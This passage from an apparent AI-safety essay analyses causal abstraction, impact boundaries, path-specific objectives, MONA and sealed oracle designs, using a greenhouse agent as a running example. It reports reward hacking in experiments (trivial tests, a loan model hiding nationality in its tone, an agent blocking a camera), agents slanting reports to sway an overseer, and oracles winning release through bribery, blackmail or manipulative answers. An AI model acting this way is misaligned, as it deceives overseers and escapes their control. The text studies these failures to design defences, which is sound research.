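Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition is too permissive. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and only one context has any probability, then any two models are exact transformations of each other, because τ can send every state of one model to the single state that the other reaches. Under this definition, a model of a greenhouse could count as an abstraction of a model of a bicycle. Choosing ω separately from τ can also hide important differences between models.

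Their τ-abstraction leaves probabilities out and derives ω from τ. An intervention X ← x, which sets the variables X to the values x, leaves certain detailed states possible. We apply τ to all of them. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states that some coarse intervention leaves possible, that intervention is the counterpart, ω_τ(X ← x). Otherwise X ← x has no counterpart. H is then a τ-abstraction of L if every coarse state corresponds to some detailed one and, for every context u and every allowed intervention,

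τ(M_L(u, X ← x)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(X ← x)).

Here M(u, i) is the state that a model reaches in context u after intervention i, and τ_U translates contexts.

Many interventions on the detailed model have no counterpart in the coarse one. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the coarse model records only each group's total. Setting every vote in a group corresponds to setting its total, but making one voter say yes has no counterpart because the total still depends on the other 32 votes.

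The voting model is what Beckers and Halpern call a constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables. They expect this strict form to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), which restates the theory in more general mathematical language, describes this form as particularly useful for AI models.

### Two greenhouses

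Suppose the greenhouse agent gives N litres of water a day to a north bed and S litres to a south bed. Some of it runs off into an east ditch and a west ditch on the neighbour's field:

East = 0.2N + 0.1S + rain in the east ditch

West = 0.1N + 0.2S + rain in the west ditch

The coarse model has one variable for water, N + S, and one for runoff, East + West. Each litre of water adds 0.3 litres of runoff, whichever bed receives it, so the coarse equation Runoff = 0.3 × Water + Rain is always right. Rubenstein and colleagues proved in general that a coarse model built from averages is exact if a unit of any input adds the same total amount to the outputs and the allowed interventions set all the inputs together, all the outputs together, or both.

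In a second greenhouse, clay lies under the north bed, which raises the coefficient in the first equation from 0.2 to 0.5. A litre of water on the north bed therefore adds 0.6 litres of runoff, while a litre on the south bed still adds 0.3. For years a single valve has divided the water equally between the beds, so the records fit Runoff = 0.45 × Water + Rain perfectly. Then the agent gets separate control of each bed. The table shows the runoff without rain.

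| North bed | South bed | Runoff, even soil | Runoff, clay in the north | Forecast from the records, clay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| 300 | 100 | 120 | 210 | 180 |
| 100 | 300 | 120 | 150 | 180 |

All three rows use 400 litres, so they are identical in the coarse model. Coarsening first gives 180, but intervening first gives 210 or 150. More records from the old valve wouldn't have revealed the error. As with LDL and HDL, the fix is to keep the two beds as separate variables.

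Total runoff can pass the test and still be the wrong variable to protect. With even soil, moving 400 litres from the south bed to the north one leaves total runoff at 120 litres but doubles the water in the east ditch from 40 litres to 80. If the neighbour's seedlings grow beside that ditch, a boundary on total runoff won't protect them.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for grouping detailed values into one coarse value: they have the same effects on later variables, or they respond in the same way to earlier variables. In the second case, the cause can change which coarse value occurs, but once we know the coarse value, the cause has no further influence on which detailed value occurs.

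Englberger and Dhami don't discuss task boundaries, but a boundary would benefit from both kinds of grouping. If the agent's actions are grouped by their effects, it doesn't matter how the agent carries out a coarse action. If the outside variables are grouped by their response to the agent, no action can change the details within a coarse value without also changing how likely that value is. In the even greenhouse, water passes the first test for its effect on total runoff. Total runoff fails the second, because the choice of bed moves water between ditches without changing the total. Few everyday variables would pass the second test exactly.

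### Measuring the error

Even the first test is hard to pass exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) say that the coarse models used in science are generally only approximately right. One of their examples is a model of El Niño that other researchers derived from detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific. Its predictions about interventions on the wind were useful but imperfect.

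They measure the error by following both routes and taking the distance d between the two coarse states at the end:

d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of max over u and i of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i))).

The maximum selects the worst context and allowed intervention, and the minimum selects the most favourable way of translating contexts. If the result is at most α, H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L. When α is zero, this is the exact definition. The user has to choose d, and can give a variable more weight or none, depending on what the model is for.

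In the clay greenhouse, the error of the old equation is

|0.6N + 0.3S − 0.45(N + S)| = 0.15 × |N − S|.

With an allotment of 500 litres, the worst case is to put all of it on one bed, so α is 75 litres.

When contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the error over contexts for each intervention, then take the largest average. For people who worry only about serious mistakes, they also suggest using the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size. This second measure suits a boundary well because a rare but serious mistake may have little effect on an average. For example, a one per cent chance of misjudging a flood by 1,000 litres adds only 10 litres to the average error.

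They consider even the worst intervention too strict a test in many cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heating to reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a heater with a fan makes this very unlikely. Their last measure therefore averages the error over an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. If a slightly worn valve never lets the two beds differ by more than 10 litres, the greenhouse error is at most 1.5 litres.

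The detailed model L only approximates the real greenhouse. Beckers and colleagues prove that if H is an exact abstraction of L, and L is within α of a better model, then H is within kα of that better model, where k is the largest factor by which coarsening can magnify a difference between detailed states. Totals and averages usually keep k small. A yes-or-no variable such as "field flooded" can make k very large, because one litre may change the value from no to yes.

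Newer work mostly varies what the comparison averages over. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) defines the error as a distance between the probability distributions that the two routes produce. Its definition of abstraction permits any map τ that reaches every coarse state, so consistency must be measured separately. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) averages over several environments and over a distribution of interventions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds a dummy variable that stands for all the detailed variables the map ignores, so that tests can include interventions on them. This matters for boundaries because side effects often arise through variables that a modeller left out.

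### A boundary within ε

These definitions come from work on models of climates, gases and voters. The newer literature on AI mostly studies the insides of neural networks. Englberger and Dhami do this, and the LessWrong post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* discusses which weights one would have to edit to change a single high-level variable. The definition below goes beyond these sources by combining the consistency condition with the comparison between a world with the agent and a baseline.

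Let Y be the outside coarse variables from now until a fixed horizon, such as total runoff on each of the next 30 days. Let b be the baseline and A the set of permitted actions. The boundary holds if, for every action a in A,

D(P(Y given do(a)), P(Y given do(b))) ≤ ε.

D is a distance between probability distributions. A convenient choice is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average shift in outcomes that turns one distribution into the other. For a single day's runoff, this distance is in litres, which a manager can understand more easily than a total variation distance of 0.38.

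The agent can't compute the real distributions, so it uses the coarse model's forecasts. Suppose that, for every permitted action and for the baseline, the forecast is within α of the truth. By the triangle inequality, the real shift is at most

forecast shift + α for the action + α for the baseline.

So the boundary holds if the agent keeps every forecast shift below ε − 2α. The average error that Beckers and colleagues measure is at least as large as the earth mover's distance, so it can serve as α.

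Suppose the manager of the clay greenhouse accepts up to 250 litres of extra runoff a day. If the agent uses its full 500 litres of water, the old equation forecasts 225 litres of extra runoff, but the real figure is 300 if all the water goes to the north bed. To allow for this error, the agent has to subtract α, which is 75 litres, from the manager's limit. It subtracts α only once because the old equation makes no error when nobody waters. The forecast shift can then be at most 175 litres, which allows about 389 litres of water. That much water adds at most about 233 litres of runoff.

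The main advantage of this definition is that people can test whether the boundary holds. A tester with a detailed simulator, or with meters in both ditches, can try an action and measure the shift, and a single shift above ε refutes the claim that it holds. The manager chooses Y, the horizon and ε according to what she cares about, but the size of α is then a fact about the greenhouse.

For a boundary, the coarse model also only has to be right about how far an action moves Y from the baseline. If it underestimates rain by 30 litres both with and without the agent, the two errors cancel and the forecast shift is still correct, so the 2α allowance is larger than necessary. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) formalizes the related point that a coarse model can be a valid abstraction for one question about the detailed model and not for another.

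### Weather and other steerable variables

The horizon can't be arbitrarily long. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a detailed model of a process over time can have an exact coarse model of where the process settles, but their theorem requires each step to bring any two states closer together. A greenhouse meets this condition if its temperature moves halfway to a steady level every hour, so a difference of 4 degrees between two starting temperatures shrinks to 1 degree in two hours.

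In the weather, small differences grow instead. After a few weeks, a coarse model can't satisfy the condition in each individual context, because the same coarse starting point leads to very different weather.

The probabilistic condition still holds beyond that point, because a forecast of the season's usual weather is right whether the vent is open or shut. But the interventions in these definitions set variables to fixed values, so the condition doesn't cover an agent that observes before choosing, like the one that timed its vent to guarantee a hurricane.

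Letting A contain policies as well as single actions would cover this agent, but the tester would again have to know what the agent can observe. Shortening the horizon removes that requirement but does not protect against later harm, such as fertiliser that takes two years to reach the neighbour's well.

### Actions that the map leaves out

The error α covers only the interventions on which somebody has checked the map. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that every one of their exact transformations would stop being exact if more interventions were allowed. For instance, they prove that a modeller can drop a variable from a model without loops if no allowed intervention touches it. If workers leave a drain cover open or shut at random, the greenhouse model can treat it as part of the noise in the runoff, but the same model is wrong if the agent can move the cover.

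A scientist can choose which interventions a model is meant to cover, but a manager has less control over what a capable agent will think of doing. The set A in the definition therefore has to actually restrict what the agent can do. Otherwise, the agent could take actions the guarantee doesn't cover.

In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a detailed model describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and a coarse model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. If somebody sets the mass to 4 kilograms, every pair of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height, so ω_τ maps this intervention to the empty one. The coarse model therefore treats it as if nobody had done anything. But if the mass was 2 kilograms before, both energies have doubled. Beckers and Halpern disallow interventions like this for that reason. A boundary check that translated the agent's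 actions through ω_τ would always approve such interventions, because the empty intervention can't change Y.

A more cautious check would reject any action with no counterpart, or with an empty one, unless somebody has shown that the action is harmless. This is similar to the reversed default for protected properties in planning. In the greenhouse, the check would reject an instruction that sets the north bed to 300 litres but doesn't set the south bed, since total water could then be anything from 300 litres up. It would accept an instruction that sets both beds. It would not protect against an action whose effects pass through something missing even from the detailed model, such as the unrecorded overflow pipe.

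### An optimiser finds the worst case

Averaging a coarse model's error over a distribution of interventions makes sense when the choice of intervention is unrelated to that error. A heater's fan, for example, does not select among distributions of heat. But an agent that searches for the best plan may favour exactly the plans that the coarse model misjudges.

If the agent divides 500 litres between the beds at random, with every split equally likely, the average error in the clay greenhouse is 37.5 litres. Now suppose the tomatoes in the north bed sell for more. The coarse model forecasts the same runoff for every split, so the agent puts all 500 litres on the north bed. The error is then 75 litres, the worst case, even though the agent was not trying to deceive the check.

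Even rare errors matter when an agent compares many plans. If a check wrongly approves one plan in a thousand, an agent that picks a plan at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking a wrongly approved one, but an agent that compares 10,000 independently drawn plans will almost certainly find at least one. If the plans that cross the boundary are also the most profitable, which is often why the boundary exists, the agent will choose one of them. The guarantee in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* doesn't cover this case. Zero error there means that the two models agree on almost every intervention under the chosen distribution, but an optimiser may choose an intervention to which that distribution gave no probability.

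A boundary therefore needs the worst-case α. One line of algebra gives it for the two beds, but nobody can check every detailed action open to an agent that can send any command to any machine on a network. The coarse model was also meant to make such checking unnecessary. Testers can search for bad cases as hard as they expect the agent to, but the worst case they find gives only a lower bound on α.

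The designer can sometimes reduce α by limiting what the agent can do. If the manager goes back to the single valve that divides the water equally, N − S is always zero, and the old equation is exact again whatever the agent prefers.

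## Limiting the causal paths an agent may use

Even with perfect forecasts, limiting how far each outside variable may move isn't enough, because the same variable can move for acceptable and unacceptable reasons. Suppose a watering plan gives a greenhouse manager a bigger tomato harvest, so her neighbour, who also grows tomatoes, loses 50 euros in sales. Runoff from the same plan kills seedlings worth 200 euros in his field. The manager may compete with her neighbour but may not flood his field, and a limit on changes to his income doesn't distinguish between the two losses.

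The pink cars raise the same problem, since exempting every consequence of painting them would permit nanomachines to replicate as well as people to notice the colour. In a parallel case from Arbital, a cure for cancer is allowed to reduce hospitals' income but not to replicate and consume the biosphere.

However, the acceptable and unacceptable consequences arise through different causal paths. People notice the cars because of their colour, which every successful plan has to change. Replication depends on what the paint is made of, which the agent can choose. A rule that exempts only the consequences of the colour would allow people noticing the cars but forbid replication. The rule works only if the causal graph has separate variables for colour and composition, since a single variable "painted" would exempt the consequences of both. Someone must still judge the consequences of the colour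 itself, for example if drivers stare at pink cars and crash.

### The effect along one route

Let Y be the neighbour's income, a the watering plan, a′ a baseline plan and M the state of his field. Y_a(M(a′)) is his income if the plan has its usual effects everywhere except on the field, which stays as it would be under the baseline. With this quantity, *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) splits the total effect in two:

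effect that bypasses the field = Y_a(M(a′)) − Y_a′

effect through the field = Y_a − Y_a(M(a′)).

Each term is an average over chance outcomes. If the neighbour would earn 1,000 euros under the baseline, 950 with competition but no runoff, and 750 under the actual plan, the effect of competition is −50 euros and the effect of runoff is −200. A boundary can limit the runoff effect and ignore the competition effect.

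*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) extended this to any set of paths. The modeler chooses which arrows may carry the change. Each equation in the model then uses the new values of variables that reach it along the chosen arrows and the baseline values of the others. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this altered model.

### Which variables an agent has a reason to control

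A rule about causal paths can limit what the agent causes or what it gains by causing it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams for the second purpose. These are causal graphs without loops that have three kinds of nodes: decisions, which the agent makes; utilities, which add up to its score; and ordinary variables. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding, and no arrow leaves a utility. Every variable except the decision has an equation, and the agent's policy supplies the equation for the decision.

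In the greenhouse, the score is the share of hours when the temperature is within the band the manager set. The decision therefore affects the score through the heater, which changes the temperature, and through the agent's reports to the manager, which can change her instruction. The decision also affects the neighbour's field through runoff, but no arrow leads from the field to the score.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if the influence of its decision on X matters to its score. Formally, for every optimal policy there is an alternative decision d such that

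E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take the agent's observations as given. U is the score, and U(X_d) is the score if X takes the value it would have after d while everything else follows from the optimal decision. This is the same construction as the neighbour's income with a dry field.

Everitt and colleagues proved that some choice of equations for a diagram produces such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. A path therefore shows that the incentive is possible but not certain. The manager's instruction lies on such a path, and the field does not. An earlier definition asked only whether the agent would benefit from setting X directly, even if its actions could not affect X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this definition gave a chess program an incentive to make its opponent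 resign at once, even if no move could bring that about.

The test also suggests repairs. A system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks can increase its reward by changing its users' opinions, because opinions affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the users' original preferences. This removes the path through opinions but still rewards posts that the users would like. If the predictions include changes of opinion that earlier posts caused, the incentive returns.

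### Scoring the agent on an instruction it did not influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this kind of repair into a general method for variables they call delicate, which are both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A reward may be hard to write because people disagree about which values of the variable are better, as with political views, or because the law forbids pursuing a particular value, as with the market price of an asset.

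The manager's instruction is delicate, since any reward for the "right" instruction would put the designer's judgement in place of hers. The method scores an action a as

U(a, Z(ā)),

where Z is the delicate variable and Z(ā) is the value it would have had if the agent had taken a default action ā. For the greenhouse agent, the steps are:

1. Mark the manager's instruction as delicate.
2. Choose a default, such as heating as usual and sending her a plain temperature log.
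3. Simulate the default and record the instruction she gives, say a band of 18 to 24 °C.
4. Simulate each candidate plan in the same weather, but with the recorded instruction in place of the one the plan would lead to.
5. Carry out the plan with the highest score.

The scores below are invented.

| Plan | Instruction that follows | Score on that instruction | Score on the recorded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
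| Heat as usual | 18 to 24 °C | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Persuade the manager, leave the heater off | 5 to 40 °C | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Persuade the manager and heat | 5 to 40 °C | 1.00 | 0.95 |

An ordinary agent persuades the manager. With the path-specific objective, persuasion adds nothing, and an agent that relies on it scores 0.40.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the simulation in step 3 a policy baseline and consider it the most principled way to find the default value. If simulating the manager under a trusted policy is too hard, the designer can use a rule for how her instructions usually change, such as a lower band every October. The crudest option is to assume that today's instruction stays in force. In each case, the value must not depend on the agent's current action. The agent can still respond when the manager really changes her mind, because its next decision starts from the instruction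 in force at that time.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the crudest option in a small simulated world where an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. If the objective holds the person's position fixed, the short path is worth nothing while the person is there, so the agent takes the long one. When the agent also took a random action 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately used the short path. They consider this adaptability desirable in many cases, but the objective gives the agent no reason to pull the person out of the river.

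The method also removes incentives for good influence. If the tomatoes would do better at 20 to 26 °C, the agent gains nothing by telling the manager. A designer could reward accurate reports separately, but would then need a way to distinguish them from slanted ones.

### Having no effect and having no incentive

An impact penalty discourages the agent from changing an outside variable for any reason, whereas a path-specific objective only ensures that the agent gains nothing by changing it. The path-specific objective avoids the stasis incentives that chaos can create, because an agent that gets no credit for its influence on the weather has no reason to calm it.

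The drawback is that removing incentives doesn't prevent accidents. The greenhouse agent never had an incentive to flood the neighbour's field, since the field doesn't affect its score, but it will do so whenever the cheapest way of watering causes a flood. Even the manager's instruction isn't fully safe. The agent is indifferent between heating as usual and heating while also persuading her, so any small advantage of the persuasive message, such as being shorter to send, would lead the agent to send it.

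Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's method requires the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to harm it. They compare this to making a user type a sentence before deleting a file store, which prevents accidents but does nothing to stop an attacker.

Their second experiment, which lacks stability, simulates a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. It treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the platform. All three ways of setting the default value slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. Preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

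A harder case arises when pursuing the score systematically causes harm. Suppose the posts a user finds most interesting also radicalise that user. A recommender that seeks clicks will choose those posts, even if its objective gives no credit for the radicalisation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept this objection, but reply that stability is a matter of degree that has to be tested, and that several earlier methods relied on it without acknowledging it. They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

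The reply is convincing for reward code. It is weaker for political preferences, because people's resistance to many competing influences is little evidence that they would resist one system that chooses most of what they read. For a field below a leaking pipe, the assumption is clearly false. A path-specific objective therefore suits variables the agent could use to raise its score, such as the manager's instruction or the power company's decisions, while a limit on effects suits variables the agent would change only as a side effect, such as the condition of the field.

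### Limits in time

A designer can try to limit an agent in time in the same two ways. Forbidding the greenhouse agent to have any effect after today would not work, since today's water will still be in the soil tomorrow. But the designer can leave everything after today out of the agent's score, so that it gains nothing by preparing for tomorrow. What it does today may still cause harm later by accident.

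Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. It can therefore learn a multi-step reward hack, a plan whose early steps make a high but undeserved reward possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead train the agent to maximise only

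r_I + r_A

at each step. Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the agent is short-sighted and its foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose the greenhouse agent can either send a slanted report on Monday that leads the manager to widen the band from Tuesday, or it can switch the heater off for a few hours to service it. The manager sees no value in the report but expects the service to be worthwhile.

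| Monday's action | Monday's score | Next six days | Approval | Ordinary total | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat as usual | 0.95 | 5.70 | 0 | 6.65 | 0.95 |
| Heat and send a slanted report | 0.94 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.94 | 0.94 |
| Service the heater | 0.85 | 5.94 | 0.20 | 6.79 | 1.05 |

The ordinary agent sends the slanted report, and the MONA agent services the heater. The manager only had to give the report no credit; she didn't need to recognise it as a trick. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval but not on any later state or reward. But it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer to win approval today.

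They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks of two steps:

- In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its rewards rose while its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model earned lower rewards and wrote better code.
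- In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided using only the summary. By construction, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the experimenters swapped the nationality and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's did not, and its score was about the best possible without nationality.
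- The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a simulated grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. With a horizon of one step, it pushed in one. When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise some horizons worked without the hack.

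The method stops working if approval depends on what happens after the model acts. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the decision-maker acted on each summary, and the result became the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. The overseer therefore has to base approval on whether a plan seems good in advance. The drawback is that a MONA agent would probably never learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37, which top Go players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't recommend the method for present systems. They add that it removes an incentive that training creates, but can't prevent a model from pursuing long plans for other reasons.

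The main follow-up so far is *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which used the data released with the original work. In that data, agents hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA. Heath replaced the exact approval with classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under exact approval. Heath attributes this to too little training, about 1,500 steps against roughly a million in the original. An agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise hacking.

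### What the graph has to get right

A path-specific objective requires the designer to have a correct causal graph and to identify the delicate variable in it. Everitt and colleagues note that designers often know part of the graph because they built the system, but that these graphs don't represent changing causal relationships well. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt add that in real settings it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables.

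It is harmless for the graph to omit a way of influencing the manager, for example through her assistant, because the objective replaces her instruction with its default value. But omitting a route from her to the score does matter. Suppose she also sets the water allotment, and the designer marked only the temperature band as delicate. Mist cools the greenhouse on hot days, so the agent gains by persuading her to allow 800 litres instead of 500. Marking her whole opinion of the greenhouse as delicate would cover both instructions, but opinions are much harder to observe and simulate than instructions.

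Even with the right graph, experiments usually can't measure the score that the method needs. Monday's temperature affects Tuesday's temperature, which should count, and the log that the manager reads before giving her next instruction, which should not. The calculation therefore needs Monday's temperature under the plan for the first route and under the default for the second, and no real greenhouse can have both. A simulator can run the same week twice, but the accuracy of its results depends on how well it models the manager. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that designers without a simulator have to rely on approximations.

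With MONA, the designer needs to know much less of the graph, because the method removes the agent's incentive to influence anything after the current step. The designer doesn't have to mark which variables are delicate, but must choose the length of a step. If a step for the greenhouse agent is a whole day, the agent can spend the morning persuading the manager to widen the band and benefit from it by noon, within the same step.

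## Designated output channels

A designer can give an agent a single designated output channel, such as a text message, and block every other way it could affect the world, instead of limiting which variables it may change or benefit from changing. The greenhouse agent would no longer control the valves or heater. It would answer the manager's questions, and she would turn the valves herself.

Such a system is an oracle, like the one in Yudkowsky's hurricane story. *Superintelligence 15*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, contrasts oracles with genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign acts on its own towards goals that may be long-term. The guide names *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) as the main paper on oracles.

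Yudkowsky argued that a powerful oracle pursues goals just as other agents do, because it has to decide what to find out, how to think about it and which of countless possible answers to give. It may therefore have reason to cause trouble. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly sealed AI affects the world through its answers. Citing the 2012 paper, they suggest that it might get itself released by feigning benevolence, by bribery or blackmail, or by giving answers whose consequences eventually lead to its release. They therefore assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would free the oracle and being free brings the highest reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary reward maximiser would give such an answer.

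### Exempting the message from the penalty

An impact penalty can close the other routes while leaving the channel open. In Armstrong and Levinstein's construction, the AI sends a message O. X is again the event that the AI comes on. A sensible message would reveal that it had, so they add a second system that sends a random message when the AI is off. Every message then has some probability either way, and the penalty becomes

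R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|.

V_w again stands for the values of the chosen outside variables in world w. Unlike the unconditioned penalty, this one conditions on the message on both sides of the comparison. A random system that types 40 characters from an alphabet of 30 would produce any particular message with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁹, but that probability doesn't affect the penalty. The penalty measures only how a world where the AI wrote the message differs from one where the same message appeared by chance.

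Suppose the only outside variable is whether the town has a power cut tonight, which normally has a probability of 1 per cent.

| What the AI does | Power cut, AI wrote the message | Power cut, same message by luck | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises watering at dawn | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Advises watering at dawn and overloads the grid through its power cable | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Persuades the manager to sabotage the grid | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

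The last row shows why Armstrong and Levinstein call this an unsafe output channel. The method confines the AI's influence to the message, but they warn that the message can still be very dangerous. The method also relies on the box that hides whether the AI is running. If the manager knew which system had written the advice, she would follow it in one case and ignore it in the other, and the method would penalize even harmless advice.

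### Conditioning on a result

The second system could also be something that writes sensibly, such as a person or a chatbot. A sensible message would then not be evidence that the AI was on, so it wouldn't need to be exempt from the penalty. But the penalty would lead the AI to imitate that system perfectly and do nothing more. To get better work out of the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein condition on a result.

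In their example, the box recommends one of a thousand stocks, chosen at random if the AI is off. If that stock outperforms all the others, the owners make an announcement, A. Without the AI, A has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The penalty, R, compares worlds where A happens and the AI is on to worlds where A happens and the AI is off. If the AI picks the winner 300 times in 1,000, it makes A 300 times as likely without increasing R, because both sets of worlds include A. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a probability pump, since it makes something more likely that could have happened anyway.

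The penalty still covers how the result came about. If the AI makes its stock win by burning down rival factories, it is penalized for the fires, which a lucky guess would not have caused. A forged announcement is also penalized, because after a lucky guess the announcement would be true. Armstrong and Levinstein note that it would be very dangerous to tell the AI to make A happen. In their design, A only has to be a reliable sign of success in a world without the AI.

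The formula's penalty doesn't apply to anything the AI does in the other 700 cases out of 1,000, where the result doesn't occur and the owners announce nothing. A second penalty, conditional on no announcement, would close this gap.

Conditioning on a result can also penalize an AI for something it did not cause. Suppose half of all years are calm, and the AI picks the winner with probability 0.5 in calm years and 0.1 in turbulent ones. Given an announcement, the probability that the year was calm is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 if the picks were random. R is then at least 0.33 if the list of variables includes the state of the market, even though the AI only gave advice.

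### Two AIs and one laser

Some tasks require a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that can deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a huge impact, so they use two, Alice and Bob. Alice's task is to output the correct x-coordinate, and Bob's is to output the correct y-coordinate. Each AI's score and penalty count only worlds in which the other is off.

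Suppose each coordinate has 1,000 possible settings, and an AI that is switched off leaves its coordinate at a random setting. If both AIs are off, the laser has a one in a million chance of hitting. If only Alice is on, the chance is one in 1,000, so a correct answer has almost no impact in the worlds she cares about. The designers make it very likely that both are on, in which case the laser hits.

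Alice incurs a penalty if she hides something in her coordinate that would do harm even with Bob off. Neither AI incurs a penalty for harm that needs both of them, but neither gains from it either. Like path-specific objectives, the design therefore relies on the AIs having no motive to cause such harm.

The arrangement fails for robots that move around and can see each other. Alice would have to act as if Bob were off while watching him work, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect her behaviour to become undefined. They consider letting each AI learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds where the other is off and apply it everywhere. But the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits all those worlds, and they found no easy way to exclude such rules.

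### The sealed box with one register

In the discussion of *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Christiano proposed a more physical version. It works as follows:

1. Put the AI in a well-insulated box, and pass all its actions through a switch that a random event X controls. If X = 0, the actions do nothing.
2. Penalize the AI for any difference it expects between the worlds with X = 1 and X = 0, counting only what happens outside the box during the next hour.
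3. Let the AI write its answer into one register, a small piece of computer memory.
4. After thirty minutes, destroy everything in the box except the register.
5. After the hour, take the register out and read it.

The answer may then change the world a great deal, but the penalty no longer applies. Unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's breakup example, this AI therefore has no reason to cancel the effects.

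Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's design was any different from an AI that cares only about the next hour, may output N bits and is blown up afterwards. He asked for a case where that simpler design fails and Christiano's succeeds. Christiano gave the example of an AI told to maximise the probability of a reward signal within the hour. Under the simpler design, it may gain by breaking out and killing everyone who could keep the signal from it. With the penalty, it would lose more by breaking out than it would gain from the signal.

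So the impact measure adds something, but Christiano described the addition as only a formal way of saying "stay in the box", and conceded that good hardware could achieve much the same. He also doubted that anyone could define the box, the hour and the event X in the AI's ontology. The AI might leave something behind that acts after the hour ends, but he thought this would be hard to do without some predictable effect outside the box during the hour, provided the destruction really wiped the box. He was very sceptical that anyone could prevent a maliciously chosen answer.

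### Rewarding only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove the motive for malicious answers. Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. A random event E, which they call an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from people. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

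I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². The oracle therefore does best by stating what it expects F to be if nobody reads the answer.

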